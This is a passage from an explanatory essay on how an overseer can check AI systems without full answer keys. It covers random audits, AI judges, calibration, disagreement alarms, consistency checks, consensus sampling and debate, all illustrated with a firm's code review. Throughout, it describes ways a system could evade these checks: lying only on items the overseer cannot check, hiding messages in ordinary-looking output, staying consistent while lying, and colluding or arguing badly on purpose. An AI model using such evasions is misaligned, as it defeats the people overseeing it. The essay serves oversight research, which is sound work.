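These numbers hold for a source that has answered a great many items, whether a hundred thousand or ten million, but the firm has only 200 functions. If a system lied about two of them, the overseer would have to check 155 for the same chance of finding a lie. If it lied about one, she would have to check 190, so she might as well have the engineer test the whole program.

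A check shows that an answer is wrong, but not why. A source that is honestly mistaken about 5% of items would make about 15 errors in 299 checks, give or take four, so three lies among them would be hard to detect. The overseer would have to examine what the errors conceal as well as count them.

The calculation also assumes that the source can't tell which items the overseer can check. If the engineer can test only short functions, a source could tell the truth about those and lie about long ones, and checking more short functions wouldn't reveal the lies. Drawing the sample after all the reports are in helps, but the engineer then has to determine the right answer for every function drawn, because if she skips the hardest ones, the audit covers only the rest. She could also plant flaws herself to get known answers with little effort, but a capable system might recognise them as planted.

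Easy anchors can mislead the overseer even if no system is lying. A system that is right on 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones will score 95% if every anchor is easy. She most needs help with the items nobody can check, and she has to assume that skill and honesty on the anchors carry over to them.

### How many labels an AI judge can save

Since each known answer takes a lot of work to obtain, another AI system can act as a judge and do most of the marking, while an engineer checks a small sample to correct the judge's bias. Suppose the judge marks 85% of a system's 10,000 answers as correct. The engineer checks 100 further answers and finds that 78 are correct, while the judge marks 84 as correct. The judge's estimate is six percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the system is 79%. This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. Its full version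 gives the judge's marks less weight when they correlate less with the true ones.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much such methods can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. However many answers the judge marks, n known answers are then worth at most

n/(1 − ρ²)

known answers without a judge. They prove that this factor is at most two if the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the system it is marking. This is the usual situation when a new system is better than any available judge.

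Here are the limits for a judge that marks 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly:

| Accuracy of the system under test | Share of the judge's "wrong" marks that are mistaken | What 100 known answers are worth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 278 |
| 90% | 50% | 164 |
| 98% | 84% | 114 |

The judge helps less as the system improves, because the system makes fewer errors for the judge to find, while the judge still makes as many mistakes of its own.

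In tests on MMLU with yes-or-no marks, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and it was often well below two. Letting the judge state a probability helped a little. The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and Dorner and colleagues expect a judge to save more labels in that case. It does apply to any easily obtained substitute for true marks, including a panel's combined answers if an overseer used them as the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. Knowing those rates from an outside source could in principle save more labels, since Dorner and colleagues treat them as unknown.

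An overseer who skips the correction and uses the judge's answers as an answer key can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. System X is right on the same 80 and 10 others, and system Y on the same 80 and 15 others. Y is more accurate, but under the judge's key X scores 90 and Y scores 85, because each correct answer that the judge missed counts as an error. When Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate, as the key for ten leading models, the ranking changed greatly.

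### What to do with weak judges

A small set of known answers can also correct a panel's confidence. Rozza and colleagues' method gave its answers a 99% chance of being right when only 77% of them were. An overseer could use the known answers to check how often answers rated 99% likely are right, and report that figure instead. This correction is called *calibration*.

Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that an overseer who can calibrate should not drop weak judges from the panel. Such an overseer can reverse the verdicts of a judge that is usually wrong, and can treat weak judges' disagreement with the others on hard items as a reason to be less confident about those items.

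Li tested this on four sets of paired responses with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Before calibration, dropping weak judges helped. On JudgeBench, for example, the five most accurate judges were right 79% of the time and the full panel 74%. After calibration, the full panel gave better probabilities than the best five on all four sets. Only one of the calibration methods gave a large improvement with about 30 known answers. The probabilities from two simpler methods hardly improved as the number of known answers grew.

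The size of these gains is doubtful. In one test on JudgeBench, calibration raised accuracy from 74% to 99.9%, although it only rescaled a single combined score. Rescaling can't normally correct a quarter of the answers, but it could if the right answer nearly always had the same label in the data, because the method could then learn to give that label every time. The argument for keeping weak judges doesn't depend on these figures, but it assumes that the overseer knows each judge's accuracy and that the judges' errors are independent. In practice, Li recommends dropping judges that are reliably worse than chance.

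The known answers should also cover the full range of difficulty. Li found that calibrating on hard items worked well for easy ones, but calibrating on easy items only partly corrected the probabilities for hard ones.

### What disagreement rules out

An overseer with no known answers can still prove that at least one of her sources is less accurate than she requires. Suppose two sources answer ten yes-or-no questions and disagree on four. Exactly one is right on each of those four, and on the other six they are both right or both wrong. Together they can have at most 4 + 2 × 6 = 16 right answers out of 20, so they can't both be more than 80% accurate. If the overseer requires 90% from each, she knows that at least one has failed.

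She doesn't know which. They could have eight right answers each, or one could have ten and the other six. If they had agreed on all ten questions, both could have had any score from zero to ten, so she couldn't have been certain that any requirement was violated.

In the firm's program, B and C disagree on 96 of the 200 functions and agree on 104. Together they have at most 96 + 2 × 104 = 304 right answers, an average of 76%. An overseer who required at least 80% from every system would therefore know that at least one of them had failed, without assuming that errors are independent or that any source is better than chance.

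*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this reasoning for any number of possible answers. Even the totals for a single source rule out many results. Suppose a source labels four items as a and six as b. Three numbers describe its results: how many of the ten items are truly a, how many of those it labels correctly, and how many true b's it labels correctly. These numbers have 286 possible combinations before the source's totals are known, and 35 afterwards. The source can have zero to four correct a's and zero to six correct b's, and these two numbers fix the third. For example, if it has three correct a's and one correct b, the other five items it labelled b are truly a. That makes eight true a's, so a combination with seven is ruled out.

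The alarm uses these constraints to check, for each possible make-up of the answer key, whether every source could meet the overseer's requirement. If no make-up allows this, at least one source does not meet the requirement.

Corrada-Emmanuel applied the alarm to 25 pairs of chatbot responses from the MT-Bench collection. GPT-4 and the collection's creators had each marked which response was better or called a tie. GPT-4 called 3 ties and the creators called 10. If there were many true ties, GPT-4 must have missed most of them, and if there were few, most of the creators' ties must have been wrong. The program checked all 351 ways the 25 correct verdicts could divide among wins for the first response, wins for the second and ties. In none of them could both graders have been more than 46% accurate on every kind of verdict. Judged by the votes of other human experts, GPT-4 had recognised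 only 14% of the ties, so the alarm was justified.

This version used only each grader's totals, so two graders with identical totals would not have triggered it even if they had disagreed on every pair. The simple count for B and C would catch such a case because it compares the reports item by item.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, stresses that the alarm has no false positives as long as the questions have right answers. People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so on such questions the alarm may mean that there is no proper answer key. The alarm takes almost no extra work because the reports already exist, but it misses most of the failures that worry an overseer. When A, B and C all predicted the reviewer, each pair disagreed on only 9.5% of functions. This is compatible with each being 95% accurate, and the alarm would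 not have gone off even though all three were wrong on 23% of functions.

### Contradictions within a source

A source can also contradict itself. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its complement and ask models about the two separately. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both "61 < 72" and "61 > 72" must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and the overseer can tell this without knowing which claim is false. The *consistency floor* is the share of pairs for which both models accept both claims.

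In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they both also accept the true claim. The floor is therefore 6 shared errors, although the actual number is 10.

In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model is as consistent as one that judges both claims correctly. More unlabelled data cannot raise the floor without an assumption about which claims are true. If we swapped which claim in a pair was true, the models' answers would stay the same, but a pair that both models had judged correctly would become a shared error.

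How much shared error the floor certifies depends on how the models answer. In tests of 15 open models, it certified 71–98% of the shared errors in their written verdicts, mostly because the models tended to say yes to everything. When Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this tendency, the share fell to 30–78%. After the correction, 8–37% of the claims that two models' verdicts both accepted were false on three of their datasets, and the floor could certify only 2–11%.

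Training can also make the floor useless. A model that learns to answer opposite questions consistently will rarely accept both claims, whether or not it becomes more accurate. A liar can avoid contradicting itself even more easily, by rejecting the true claim when it accepts the false one. The method therefore mainly detects careless errors.

It also doubles the number of questions, and someone has to write the complements correctly. "This function exposes all customer data" and "this function exposes no customer data" are not complements, because both are false if it exposes some. In that case, a model that rejected both would be right, and one that accepted both would have made two mistakes.

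The floor gives a minimum rate of shared errors but doesn't identify the remaining ones. An overseer with access to the models' internal activity could use it to decide what to check by hand. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples to rank the claims that two models both accepted. Shared errors made up 31–48% of the top tenth, compared with 5–18% of a random selection. The detector did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of data, where an overseer would most want help. Its AUROC fell from 0.82 to about 0.65.

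### Declining to answer

An overseer can leave some items undecided. The simplest rule is to accept only unanimous answers. A, B and C agree on 68 of the 200 functions, and if their errors are independent, they are right on 95% of those. This leaves the other 132 functions undecided. The rule fails when the systems share errors, as it did for Kohli's nine judges, whose unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

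Unanimity is rarely possible when the systems write programs or essays, because two of them will hardly ever produce the same text. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces exact agreement with a comparison of probabilities. A language model can calculate how likely it would have been to write any given text. If one model has hidden a message in ordinary-looking text, it can be provably impossible to find the message by reading, but the other models would have been very unlikely to write that exact text.

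The algorithm takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It then makes up to R attempts:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Ask every model for the probability that it would have written this answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the answer with that probability.
4. If the answer isn't accepted, try again. After R failed attempts, give no answer.

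Suppose two of three models are safe. If the models assign probabilities of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 to an answer, the algorithm accepts it 95% of the time (0.19/0.20). If a malicious model assigns 0.6 to its own answer and the others assign it 0.001 and 0.002, the algorithm accepts it less than 1% of the time.

The risk bound follows from the third step. In any one attempt, the probability that the algorithm produces a particular answer is the average probability that all k models assign to it, multiplied by the acceptance probability. The average over all k cancels, leaving the average of the s lowest probabilities. That average can't be higher than the average for the s safe models, whatever probabilities the other models assign. Over R attempts, the probability of an unsafe answer is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The bound holds for every possible set of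 unsafe answers, so "unsafe" doesn't have to be defined beforehand.

The difficulty is getting an answer at all. The *overlap* between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they never give the same answer. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the algorithm fails to answer with a probability of at most 0.9 to the power R. Suppose each safe model has a one-in-a-million risk of an unsafe answer:

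| Attempts allowed (R) | Highest risk of an unsafe answer | Highest chance of no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 90% |
| 10 | 10 in a million | 35% |
| 30 | 30 in a million | 4% |

With such careful models, thirty times the risk may still be tolerable. An overlap of 0.2 is plausible for short, tightly specified answers, but for long free text the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. Two honest systems that write a login function will use different names, comments and structure, and each will assign the other's version an extremely low probability. The algorithm would then almost never answer. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and leave most of the work on increasing overlap to future research.

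The algorithm was tested on 30 requests for images, using three sources. Two were ordinary, and the third hid a credit card number in its images. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It declined 37% of requests when it had one attempt and none when it had four. However, the test was easy because both ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made that source conspicuous.

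The bound compares the result with the safest models, so it offers no protection when those models share the dangerous behaviour. It also covers only one request at a time, and small risks add up over many requests. An overseer who rents commercial systems would need each provider to calculate the probability of text that other systems wrote.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always answers. After R failed attempts, it takes up to s of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. It then returns the one that gets the highest total from the k − s models that found it most probable. The new bound is

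R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × (risk of a forced answer)

where Z is the probability that any one attempt succeeds. The paper treats the second term as negligible and reports safer and more useful results than the original algorithm. But the term is small only if the models overlap enough. With Z = 0.1 and ten attempts, the variant forces an answer 35% of the time, and with Z = 0.001 it does so 99% of the time. The original algorithm would have declined in exactly these cases. The rule for choosing a forced answer can even help an attacker, since a malicious model can give its own text a very high probability.

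### Letting the systems argue

None of these methods uses the reasons for an answer. In *debate*, two systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, decides between them. If A calls function 17 open and B calls it safe, A can point to the line that skips the password check and B has to explain why this does no harm. The overseer may be able to settle that narrow point even though she could not have found the line herself. Debate requires a judge to spend time on every disputed item and to understand the arguments.

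In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were 88% accurate after a debate and 60% accurate without one, while AI judges were 76% and 48% accurate. The debaters could quote the story, which gave judges evidence they would otherwise have lacked.

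That advantage seems to matter a lot. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tested weaker AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The results were mixed when both had the same information, as in mathematics and logic problems. Debate did consistently better than letting a single system argue for an answer that the researchers had randomly assigned it. Both studies used models that are now far behind the best, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

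The firm's case lies in between. The overseer has the whole program, so the debaters have no secret text to quote, but they can show her where to look, which is useful because she can't read all of it. This should help most when a system claims that a function is open, since it can point to a specific flaw. A claim that something is absent is harder to argue for. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a statement such as "this image contains no secret messages" would fit into a debate.

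Debate also gives the overseer nothing to judge when all three systems call a function safe, unless she orders one of them to argue the other side. That system may miss the flaw if it shares the others' mistake, and it can argue badly on purpose if it is colluding with them. For those functions she still needs the engineer and a random sample.
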